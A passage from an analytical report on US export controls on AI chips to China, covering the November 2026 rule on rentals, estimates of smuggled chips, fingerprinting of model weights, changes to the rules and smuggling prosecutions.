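12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

With eight H100s per server, a data centre exceeds the limit at its 95th full server. ChinaTalk estimates that one B200, from the next generation of chips, is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so the limit would be roughly 300 B200s.

At peak speed, 758 H100s would need about five months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, and more than four years to perform 10^26. The limit therefore lets Chinese companies rent enough computing power for small models, but far less than they would need to compete at the frontier.

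A rental of this size is also far too small for an outsider to find. Its chips draw about half a megawatt, while Epoch AI's satellite method often misses sites under 100 megawatts. To enforce the limit, BIS will need contracts, billing records and honest answers from the operator.

The limit applies to computing capacity, so BIS does not have to find out what anyone is computing. But the rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies run. A company with a large recommendation system could claim the exemption for thousands of GPUs and later load a language model onto some of them. Because general-purpose GPUs can run both, enforcing the exemption requires knowing how the chips are used, which the capacity limit otherwise makes unnecessary. The operator may be able to tell the two workloads apart from the chips' power draw and memory use, but an exporter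 in another country probably cannot.

Customers can also get around the limit by splitting a rental. BIS partly anticipated this by adding up "linked" data centres, which share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. A customer with 300 H100s in each of three linked sites has 900 and is over the limit. If the same customer rents 300 from each of three unconnected providers, each provider can be under it. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest, so the rule may encourage some operators to break up their networks.

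This kind of splitting works better for small users than for large ones. To replace a million H100-equivalents, Chinese companies would need more than 1,300 unconnected data centres, each just below the limit. They would also have trouble training one large model across them.

It is less clear how the limit applies to several customers at one site. Morrison Foerster describes it as covering the power that a data centre provides to "companies", while Wiley's summary uses "an entity". A site with three unrelated Chinese customers, each using 300 H100s, would exceed the limit under the first description but not the second. Until BIS clarifies this, a cautious operator will assume the stricter reading.

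### The first two weeks

Companies reacted quickly, and some went further than the rule required. Sellers of Nvidia chips told neoclouds that they would supply nothing if any of the capacity went to Chinese customers, according to a CNBC report that Stan summarises in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (2026). Nvidia's own earlier limit for Chinese companies was half of a customer's GPUs, or 5,000 in a data centre with 10,000 H100s. The rule allows 757 without a licence.

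Nanos and colleagues cite a Korean report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the new list. Banks have reportedly paused loans for related projects. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule.

That sum is hard to convert into an amount of computing. It would rent about 200,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips for a year at the late-November price of $7.19 an hour reported by The Business Times. Large customers usually sign longer contracts at lower prices, so the true number could be quite different. The figure also includes both delayed and cancelled business, and some of the delayed business may resume once BIS has granted licences.

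When a contract is cancelled, other customers can still use the chips. Stan reports that thousands of B300s have gone up for sale since the rule took effect and that Asian data centres are looking for American customers. The rental price of a B300 fell by about 7%, from $7.72 at the end of October, though some of that fall may have come before the rule. Such a small fall in a market that has just lost some of its keenest customers suggests that others want the capacity. The rule can keep Chinese companies from using a chip in Johor, but it does little to reduce the total amount of AI computing.

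The Business Times reports that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power. If Moonshot is right, it has relied heavily on rented chips to keep up, which is evidence against ChinaTalk's view that they are of little use for large-scale training.

This is a forecast from unnamed people familiar with the matter. It assumes a complete loss of access, but the rule allows small rentals and lets larger ones continue under licence. Moonshot could also obtain more chips in China or find a way to train with fewer. Even after a doubling, the company would still release models, only more slowly, so denial would have succeeded without showing a power to stop the work.

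The delay at Z.AI, another Chinese developer, is weaker evidence. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One of The Business Times' sources blames the delay partly on American companies' safeguards against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. The rule was only a week old when the report came out, so it can hardly have delayed a model due that month, though the source says the rule could push the release into 2027. In the meantime, Z.AI released a model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5 and said it matched others with 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

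SemiAnalysis expects Chinese companies to move their training to China and keep running models overseas. The threshold gives them a reason to, because a developer can run copies of a model at many small, unconnected sites, while training a large model works best with thousands of chips close together.

### What industry objects to

The complaint with the best legal basis is that BIS is changing the terms for companies that followed its own advice. For seventeen years, BIS's official opinion was that renting out computing power was not an export. Morrison Foerster says the new rule also contains "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. If BIS acts on those assertions, operators could face penalties for contracts they had good reason to think were lawful. Nvidia has warned its customers of possible lawsuits over Chinese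 clients (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). The 90-day period helps with contracts that are still running, but it does not settle the status of past ones.

BIS also put the rule into effect before asking for comments, which companies can send until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be among the main subjects of those comments. Sellers and banks are not waiting for the final version, so much of the rule's effect will already have happened by the deadline.

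Another objection is that finding out who the customer is takes work. The rule requires "robust due diligence", including on indirect ownership. An American cloud company with a legal department can probably manage this, but a small Thai provider may find it cheaper to refuse anyone who might be Chinese. This would explain why the sellers' limit is zero, since they don't have to investigate customers they turn away. It also means the rule will exclude some people BIS never intended to exclude.

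American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* argues more broadly that the Remote Access Security Act and a related bill would probably limit AI development in the United States as well as among its adversaries. Early evidence on the November rule suggests the opposite for the United States in the short run, since American customers may get capacity that Chinese companies have had to give up. The long-run risk, that foreign data centres will turn to Chinese chips as the supply grows, is more serious. China has also threatened countermeasures, which could harm American companies that have nothing to do with cloud rental.

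### Whether fewer providers make oversight easier

Unlike a sale, rental also gives a government a provider that can measure the customer's use and close the account. The US government could more easily monitor and stop Chinese developers' use of chips if they all rented from Amazon than if they bought the same chips.

US policy in 2026 has not followed this logic consistently. In January, BIS introduced case-by-case review of sales to China for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (Federal Register, 2026). The H200 is within both limits. Ten months later, BIS restricted the rental of the same chip in Malaysia. Both transactions need a licence, but a sale approved by mistake is much harder to undo than a rental.

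The move to the cloud also concentrates computing power in fewer companies. Of the five American companies that hold most of the world's AI computing power, four run large cloud businesses. A regulator could question four companies much more easily than it could inspect thousands of server rooms. The exemption for American companies in the five newly listed countries may increase this concentration, because those companies can now get chips there more easily than their local rivals.

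So far, the information has mostly stayed with the providers. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their computing power served companies from China, and none would say. The newsletter could not compel an answer, but its author argues that the government also lacks the information it needs and would have to require it by law. Concentration reduces the number of companies such a law has to cover, but the law is still needed.

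Concentration among large providers also helps least with neoclouds, the smaller companies it leaves out. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese use of neoclouds is the least understood part of the estimate. Johor has examples of both kinds of provider. In the cluster that involves ByteDance and Oracle, the US government can question Oracle, an American company with a great deal to lose. At the YTL site, it would have had to discover that Speedmatrix existed before it could ask about Alibaba. The two sites are in the same part of Malaysia and could hold identical chips, so a regulator can infer almost nothing from their location about how well it can oversee them.

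The November rule somewhat weakens this advantage. If Chinese companies stop renting chips and train at home, the United States loses the chance to monitor their work through the providers, but it delays that work, perhaps for a long time if Moonshot's forecast is right. BIS could keep some of the monitoring and some of the delay by licensing large rentals on condition that the provider reports how they are used, though Chinese companies might then prefer slower chips that the United States can't monitor.

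## How many controlled chips have reached China

Unlike rental, smuggling moves the chip itself into China, so it tests the most basic aim of export controls, which is to keep restricted hardware out of a country. Because nobody has counted the smuggled chips, researchers estimate the number from court cases, press reports, dealers' offers and customs records. Their central estimates are several hundred thousand by the end of 2025. They try to count only chips that physically entered China in breach of the controls, excluding rented computing power and chips made by Chinese companies.

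### The documented cases

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists twelve cases from 2024 and 2025 in which prosecutors or journalists described controlled chips that had allegedly gone to China or gone missing. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for almost 90% of the computing power:

| Alleged case | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
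| Supermicro, an American server maker | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | 27,000 | 30,000 |

The smaller cases range from six chips to about ten thousand. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations.

US prosecutors accuse several Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers. They say that most of the servers went to China, though the only exact figure they give for those is $510 million. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) supports this claim by noting that servers worth $2.5 billion would need over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while Thailand, where a Bangkok company reportedly received them, has only a few hundred megawatts in total.

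The Megaspeed case is weaker. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it audited the company in late 2025. Epoch AI counts the other 50,000 as documented. Nvidia has since said it identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, but it didn't say how many it found there. Grunewald reports that Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, and that two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

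If every missing Megaspeed chip were accounted for, the documented total would fall to about 171,000 H100-equivalents. Counting only $510 million worth of the servers in the Supermicro case would lower it further, to about 60,000. That seems too strict, given what prosecutors say about the rest of the servers, but much of the total depends on these two disputes. Epoch AI rightly treats the documented figure as neither a minimum nor a maximum.

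### From cases to a total

To get from the cases to a total, Epoch AI made two separate calculations. One starts from chips leaving the legal supply chain. It discounts the documented cases, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, and then allows for smuggling that nobody has found out about:

total = documented chips × share that really arrived ÷ detection rate

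The detection rate is the share of all smuggling that prosecutors and journalists have discovered. Its median in the model is about 25%. The main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, but a footnote gives 10% to 60%. The model's median estimate is 530,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The detection rate affects this result more than anything else. Working backwards from the medians suggests that the model counts about 130,000 of the 282,000 documented H100-equivalents as real and delivered. That would mean a total of 1.3 million at a detection rate of 10%, and about 160,000 at 80%. Varying the detection rate alone nearly reproduces the whole range. The general discount for inaccurate reporting matters much less, because its range of 61% to 94% changes the total by a factor of only about 1.5.

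Nobody has measured a detection rate for chip smuggling, so Epoch AI borrowed from estimated detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects investigators to detect a larger share of chip smuggling than of drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender also reveals the earlier deals. This argument is reasonable for a company with billions of dollars in invoices but less convincing for a dealer who sells a few dozen chips a month.

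The other calculation is based on sales inside China, where selling the chips is legal and dealers therefore advertise. It multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an estimate for buyers who don't use dealers. In 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors and the New York Times nearly 100 stores, so the model uses a range of 38 to 150 dealers for that year. Sales per dealer are much less certain, ranging from about 200 to 12,000 chips. For example, 75 dealers selling 2,000 chips each would sell 150,000 in total. If dealers handled 82% of the trade, the model's median, the total including other sales would be about 183,000.

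The dealer calculation gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI averaged the two calculations, giving more weight to the documented cases, and got 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The two methods gave similar answers, which is encouraging, but the final range is probably too narrow. Its low end is above the low end of either estimate, because an average is very low only when both estimates are. Narrowing the range this way is fair only if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, and here five of the twelve cases are evidence for both, and the same newspapers supplied much of the rest. Epoch AI also calls it "almost certain" that the true number exceeds 300,000, which is slightly stronger than its model supports, since the model gives at least a one in twenty chance that it doesn't.

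### Why the estimate for 2024 looks so much smaller

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), an earlier report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Those chips would have supplied 1% to 40% of the computing power China acquired that year for training models (median 10%) and 1% to 30% of what it acquired for inference, or running them (median 6%). The share for inference is probably lower because China could then legally buy the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip better suited to inference than to training.

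A median of 10% sounds very different from Epoch AI's finding that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's total. But the 10% covers one year's additions, while the third covers everything China had accumulated by the end of 2025. The estimates are fairly close when they cover the same year. For 2025, the table uses ChinaTalk's estimate in place of CNAS's:

| | CNAS (2024) and ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
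|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |

For 2024, Epoch AI estimates 24% more chips than CNAS but 54% more computing power, because it assumes that more of the chips were H100s and H200s and fewer were older A100s. For 2025, it assumes that about half were Blackwells, which are more powerful still. There is good evidence for that assumption. The Financial Times found that the B200, a Blackwell chip, was the most sought-after and most widely available chip on China's black market, and many of the chips in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases were Blackwells.

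CNAS also lacked data on the two largest cases, which became public only after its report came out in June 2025. It extrapolated from known orders, many of them for hundreds or thousands of chips. As a rough check, it searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls these data "patchy and likely unreliable", and sellers can advertise chips they don't have.

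The amount of smuggling also changed. In April 2025, the United States stopped unlicensed sales of the H20, of which China had imported almost $18 billion worth. The Financial Times found that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of chips over about the next three months. CNAS had expected smuggled chips to become a larger share of the supply once legal sales shrank. So a rise in smuggling can partly reflect a stricter rule, and doesn't necessarily mean that the rule has become easier to evade.

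Two of the three estimates draw on the third, from CNAS, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure for 2024 forward, and Epoch AI took most of its assumptions about dealers from CNAS. If CNAS badly misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, all three estimates contain that error.

### Evidence from customs records

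Customs records provide a more independent check, because none of these estimates used them as a main input. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap of $3.2 billion. Since owning the chips is legal in China, an importer has less reason to hide them from Chinese customs than an exporter has to hide them from Malaysian customs.

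At the prices in the Supermicro case, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. If the Malaysian gap consisted entirely of smuggled AI servers, it could therefore account for a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate.

Probably not all of it did. Countries' trade figures rarely match, for reasons that have nothing to do with crime:

- China records where goods were made, but an exporting country records where it sends them. If a factory in Malaysia builds a server and sells it through Hong Kong, China counts an import from Malaysia, and Malaysia counts an export to Hong Kong.
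- The customs category includes ordinary servers, which need no licence. Nanos and colleagues acknowledge that manufacturers also build general-purpose servers for China.
- Import values usually include freight and insurance, which export values leave out.
- Goods that leave one country in December may arrive in another in January.

Freight and timing could hardly account for the difference between $0.6 billion and $3.8 billion. Sales through a third country could, especially if many of the servers were ordinary ones. The rule about origin also makes the Malaysian gap understate smuggling, because a server built in Taiwan and smuggled through Malaysia should appear in China's records as Taiwanese and so add nothing to the gap. The data support little more than Juniewicz's claim that the pattern is "consistent with" smuggling.

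The Malaysian gap is also small compared with Malaysia's legitimate trade. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, reports that Malaysia imported $5.33 billion of GPUs between February and April 2025. Even if the whole two-year gap were smuggled chips, it would be less than those three months of imports.

The mismatch is much larger in Taiwan's records. Nanos and colleagues found that the value of servers China reports receiving from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending. Much of this gap must come from the rule about origin that they describe, so it is weaker evidence than the prices. Servers from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers. They conclude that at least $11 billion of the trade in 2026 involved AI chips.

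The price argument is fairly persuasive for 2026, but prices rose that high only that year, so it doesn't show what was in the Malaysian servers of 2024 and 2025. Some of the $11 billion could also be legal. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s have entered China under the new American licences. At $25,000 each, the price of an H100 in some of the documented cases, they would be worth about $1 billion. Nanos and colleagues call their public trade data "infallible", which seems inconsistent with their explanation of why such data often disagree.

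Malaysian customs officers stopped 72 servers worth about $13 million in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). They stopped another shipment, worth $12.2 million, in October, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The two seizures total about 0.2% of $11 billion. The customs gap is evidence of far more trade than officers have stopped, but it appears only after the goods have arrived and can't be used to identify individual servers.

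### From 56 chips to 1.5 gigawatts

The investigative non-profit C4ADS (2026) counted only chips that appear by name in Chinese government records and trade data. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments from 2023 to 2025, worth about $13.4 million, that reached Hong Kong or mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia.

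These figures are among the most solid available and by far the smallest, with a combined value of about half a percent of the Malaysian customs gap. C4ADS says they "almost certainly understate" the real volume, because it searched only a limited set of documents. They establish that controlled chips reach China but give very little indication of how many. The $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware mentioned in the same report is everything Megaspeed imported into Southeast Asia, so it does not belong in a total for China.

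Small purchases can still matter if the controls are meant to keep chips from the Chinese military. Most of the institutions that bought the 56 chips have ties to the government and the defence industry. If the chips were H100s running at peak speed, they would need almost six years to reach the EU's training threshold of 10^25 operations, but many military uses of AI need far less computing.

At the other extreme, Nanos and colleagues estimate that China has more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. They first published the figure in November 2026, when Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converted it into as many as 1.5 million GPUs. Colossus 2 provides about 1.1 million H100-equivalents with 946 megawatts. At the same ratio, 1.5 gigawatts would provide about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, above the top of Epoch AI's range. Older chips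 do less computing per watt, so the total would be lower if many of the chips are H100s.

The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025 and smuggling evidently continued. If the $11 billion figure for 2026 is right, that money would have bought about 620,000 H100-equivalents at the Supermicro prices, almost as many as in the previous two years combined. But SemiAnalysis sells its chip data to subscribers, and the 1.5-gigawatt figure depends partly on private sources. Its analysts may well know more than anyone else who has published on the subject. Still, outsiders can check only the customs figures, so the 1.5-gigawatt figure deserves less weight than an estimate with published assumptions.

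Two people told The Information that a Megaspeed executive had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China, according to Grunewald. That would be about half of the chips in Epoch AI's central estimate. It is unclear how many of them are chips that Megaspeed bought, so adding them to the documented cases could count some chips twice.

### Smuggled chips in Chinese laboratories

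Several reports name Chinese developers that use the chips. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* reports that six people told The Information that DeepSeek was training its next major model on thousands of smuggled Blackwells. Nvidia dismissed such reports as "far-fetched", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries far-fetched reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*.

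In November 2026, the non-profit Unemployment Labs published technical evidence that doesn't depend on unnamed sources. Its paper, *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, examined weights that Chinese companies had released publicly. Before training, a developer sets a model's weights to random numbers. The chip divides this work among many parallel threads, and the number of threads affects where each random number goes. Training changes the numbers but leaves traces of the originals. The group searched for the hardware settings that best reproduced those traces.

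Six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same companies matched the older Hopper generation. The researchers confirmed two of the matches on real Blackwells. Owen (2026) points out in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* that the researchers ruled out an AMD chip as the explanation for only one model.

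The traces show only which kind of chip created the starting values. The same kind of chip probably did the training, but the traces don't prove it. They also don't show where the chip was, because a Blackwell in Johor leaves the same pattern as one in Shanghai. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) mentions overseas data centres as a possible source. Moonshot reportedly depends heavily on rented chips, so legal rental could explain the whole result in its case.

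Chinese financing filings are more direct evidence that the chips are in China. According to Grunewald, they show Moonshot renting banned Nvidia servers there from a drone distributor. Moonshot disputes the filings.

These findings are more useful for judging who has the chips than how many there are. Even 5,000 smuggled B200s at DeepSeek would equal only about 12,500 H100s, or 2% of the central estimate for China. The forensic method gives outsiders a new way to see what hardware a developer has used without entering a building or asking permission, but it works only while companies keep publishing their weights.

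### 3% of the world or a third of China

The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million from legal imports and its own factories, with the smuggled chips on top. The same estimate therefore looks small or large depending on the comparison:

| Smuggled H100-equivalents | Share of the world's stock | Share of China's stock |
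|---|---|---|
| 290,000 (low) | 1.5% | 19% |
| 660,000 (median) | 3.3% | 35% |
| 1.6 million (high) | 8% | 57% |

Denying China chips seems to have mostly worked, since smugglers had strong reasons to bring in as many as they could and still got only 3% of the world's supply. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States. If that share also held at the end of 2025, the United States had about eight times as much computing power as China, and would have had about twelve times as much without smuggling.

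But smuggling also increased China's own stock by more than half, so the controls denied Chinese developers much less than policymakers intended. The smuggled chips had roughly as much computing power as xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time. The world's total hardly matters to a Chinese company that wants to train a model. One documented order was for 2,400 H100s, which at peak speed could perform 10^25 operations in about seven weeks and 10^26 in sixteen months. A single smuggled order can therefore be enough to train a large model. A frontier model takes many such orders in one place, and much of the reported trade was in lots of a few hundred chips or fewer.

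The smuggled 3% would not stand out in sales figures. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 466,000 chips were smuggled in two years, which is roughly equal to the difference between its own count of Blackwell sales and Jensen Huang's.

An analyst who judged what China can do by adding up licensed sales and Chinese production would have missed about a third of the computing power in the country, or more than half at the high end of the range. Investigators have learned a good deal about particular companies, usually long after the chips had moved. But the high estimate is more than five times the low one, a much wider margin than satellite images usually leave for the power of a single large data centre.

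## Whether leaks come from the technology or from enforcement

Smuggled AI chips may get through because of the technology or because of how the government wrote and enforced the controls, and even a reliable count of the chips would not show which. An AI server fits on a pallet, has legitimate uses at thousands of companies, and works just as well after it is resold, so some would leak under almost any rules. But the government also wrote the controls loosely, changed them often, and assigned few people to enforce them. Better drafting and more inspectors could fix those problems, but they wouldn't make servers harder to hide or resell.

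If leaks come mainly from the technology, chips should keep leaking at about the same rate after officials close a gap, and they should get past careful checks. If leaks come from weak enforcement, chips should flow mostly through places where no rule applied or nobody looked, and a serious check should usually stop a shipment. The United States has never policed AI chips strictly for long enough to allow a clean comparison, so the evidence is limited to the history of the rules, a handful of court cases, and comparisons with other smuggled goods.

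### Four years of changing rules

| Date | What the US government did | What stayed open or changed back |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences to sell the most powerful AI chips to China | Nvidia could sell versions with slower links |
| November 2023 | Covered those versions, and Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries | Most other buyers in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand needed no licence |
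| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licence requirement | BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule |
| April 2025 | Stopped unlicensed sales of the H20 to China | Officials began approving licences that summer |
| January 2026 | Opened the H200 to case-by-case licences for China | This reversed a presumption of refusal |
| May 2026 | Stated that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed licences | Data centres could keep using the chips they had |
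| November 2026 | Required licences for five more countries and for large rentals | Chinese companies could still buy chips inside the United States |

The October 2022 export controls covered a chip only if it was both fast and able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links, and sold them to China legally until BIS changed the limits a year later.

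The gap over foreign subsidiaries was a drafting accident. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* traces how it arose. From 17 November 2023, a seller needed a licence to supply controlled chips to a company anywhere in the world if the seller knew that the company's headquarters or ultimate parent was in China. In January 2025, BIS moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into the AI Diffusion Rule's new worldwide licence requirement. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and exporters could reasonably ask whether the older requirement still applied.

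BIS took a year to answer, publishing guidance on 31 May 2026 that the requirement had remained in effect all along. Reuters described the guidance as closing a potential loophole that the Commerce Department had created, and quoted one unnamed chip industry source who estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips had been exported through it. If that estimate is right, a badly placed clause let through roughly as many chips as Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved in all of 2025. The chips went to subsidiaries in places like Malaysia, not to China itself, but the 2023 rule was meant to stop those sales too.

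The guidance removed a defence for future sellers. Under the 2023 wording, an exporter had a defence if it did not know its customer was Chinese-owned, although US export law can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Hogan Lovells explains that the requirement now applies under strict liability, so BIS can penalise an exporter that did not know. The guidance did not require honest data-centre operators to stop using chips they had already received.

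ChinaTalk estimates that about three quarters of the foreign computing power available to Chinese companies came from legal purchases and remote use, and about a quarter from smuggling. So the rules themselves allowed most of it. The technology also contributed, because a company can rent chips in another country and use them remotely, which it couldn't do with a missile part. But BIS could have written a rule on rental in 2022, and when it finally did, sellers reacted within days.

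### Selling the H200 while prosecuting its smugglers

In December 2025, the US government announced that it would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. The government takes a 25% fee on the sales, according to *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026). The Wire China reports that on the day of the announcement, the Justice Department said it had broken up a ring that smuggled Nvidia chips to China, many of them H200s.

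The rule that followed on 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), attaches a list of conditions to the case-by-case review:

- **Supply:** the sale must not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity that American customers need.
- **Quantity:** the total computing power of the chip shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States.
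- **Testing:** an American laboratory with no stake in the deal must confirm the chips' performance before export. It may test a sample of its own choosing from each batch.
- **Users:** the chips may not go to military users, including by remote access. The exporter must list the intended remote users from China and six other countries and describe how the buyer will screen its customers.
- **Models:** a buyer that rents out the chips must not pass on model weights trained on them to anyone the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees.

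The rule is fairly strong on what leaves the United States, because the evidence for its first three conditions is there and is easy to check. It is weak on the other two conditions, which concern what happens in a Chinese data centre after delivery. BIS promises to confirm the exporter's statements by "any methods it deems appropriate", but it has few methods available there, and an inspector would find no trace of a copied file of weights.

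It also produced an odd ranking of risks. A Chinese company that wants H200s in Shanghai gets a case-by-case review, while its subsidiary in Germany still faces a presumption of denial. Smugglers would gain more from lenient review of exports to Germany, because it is a more plausible destination to declare.

Reversals like these cause problems even when each one is defensible. Exporters have to guess which rule officials will enforce, and foreign governments have less reason to police a restriction that Washington may soon relax. The reversals also make it harder to tell what causes leaks. Legal H200 sales should reduce H200 smuggling, so a fall in seizures or black-market listings after January 2026 would not necessarily mean that enforcement had improved.

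### One agency and a very large trade

Congress gave BIS $191 million for the 2024 fiscal year. With that money and several hundred employees, the bureau had to license and police American exports of chips and many other goods, from machine tools to missile parts. At the time, one export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

The GPUs that Malaysia alone imported in three months of 2025 cost about 28 times BIS's annual budget, and the servers that one intermediary bought in the Supermicro case cost 13 times that budget. If the H200s that have entered China under licence were worth about $1 billion, as Grunewald's count implies, the US government's 25% fee on those sales would be about $250 million, more than it spent on the whole bureau in 2024.

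An agency's budget does not measure how well it works, and BIS has help from customs, the FBI and foreign police. In a joint statement on 16 November 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) claimed an "extremely strong track record" and an eighteen-fold rise in export-control penalties over the previous administration. The statement gives no dollar figures, and the rise covers all export cases, so it is weak evidence about chip enforcement. Still, one officer can visit only a small fraction of the data centres in Southeast Asia. The controls have relied mainly on sellers to check their own customers.

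### What the prosecutions show

The same statement counts seventeen defendants in six investigations of chip smuggling since January 2025. Five of the cases involve fourteen people:

| Case | Hardware | Status when last reported |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, November 2025 | 400 A100s allegedly exported; ten supercomputers with H100s, and 50 H200s, stopped | Four people charged |
| Houston, December 2025 | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, including attempted exports | One man and his company pleaded guilty; two others pleaded not guilty |
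| Supermicro, March 2026 | $2.5 billion of servers bought by an intermediary; at least $510 million allegedly diverted in a few weeks | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one fugitive |
| Georgia, March 2026 | $170 million order, never completed | Three people charged |
| California, October 2026 | More than $300 million of servers allegedly smuggled | One man charged |

Only some of this is proven. In the Houston case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, admitted smuggling and unlawful exports, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the company had smuggled about $160 million of chips, but that figure includes attempted exports. Prosecutors estimate about $50 million worth reached China, according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips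 to China*.

In the Supermicro case, the contractor Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). His plea makes it much more likely that the scheme existed, but it doesn't show how much of the $2.5 billion of equipment went to China. Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw denies the charges, and prosecutors have charged neither Supermicro nor Nvidia.

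Greg Lui, the defendant in the October case, owned a computer business near Los Angeles called EarthMade. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) describes false paperwork and shipments through third countries. Lui is charged with conspiring to break export-control law, smuggling, and conspiring to launder money. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) adds that two Malaysian shipping companies allegedly paid EarthMade more than $176 million in ten months of 2024. Shipping companies are normally paid to move goods and do not buy them, so a bank or supplier that looked at these payments would have had good reason to question them.

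All five cases involve Southeast Asia as a transit point or supposed destination. Until November 2026, most buyers in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand needed no licence, so a smuggler only had to name a believable buyer there. In one Los Angeles case, the paperwork looked valid when the goods left the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). This pattern fits the enforcement explanation well, but it would be stronger evidence if investigators had looked equally hard at other routes. Southeast Asia would also be convenient for smugglers under stricter rules, because it is close to China and has many real data centres.

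### A check that worked and a check that failed

The Georgia case suggests that ordinary questions can stop a large order. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, Tommy Shad English ordered 750 servers in October 2023 for a company in Thailand, signed a certificate that they were not going to China, and paid more than $20 million in advance. During a compliance review, English asked the server maker to add two partners to the emails. The server maker noticed that one partner's company was in China, and found it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the list. The chipmaker then tried to verify the Thai user and could not. The sale did not go through, nor did English's order for 500 servers in the name of a different Thai company.

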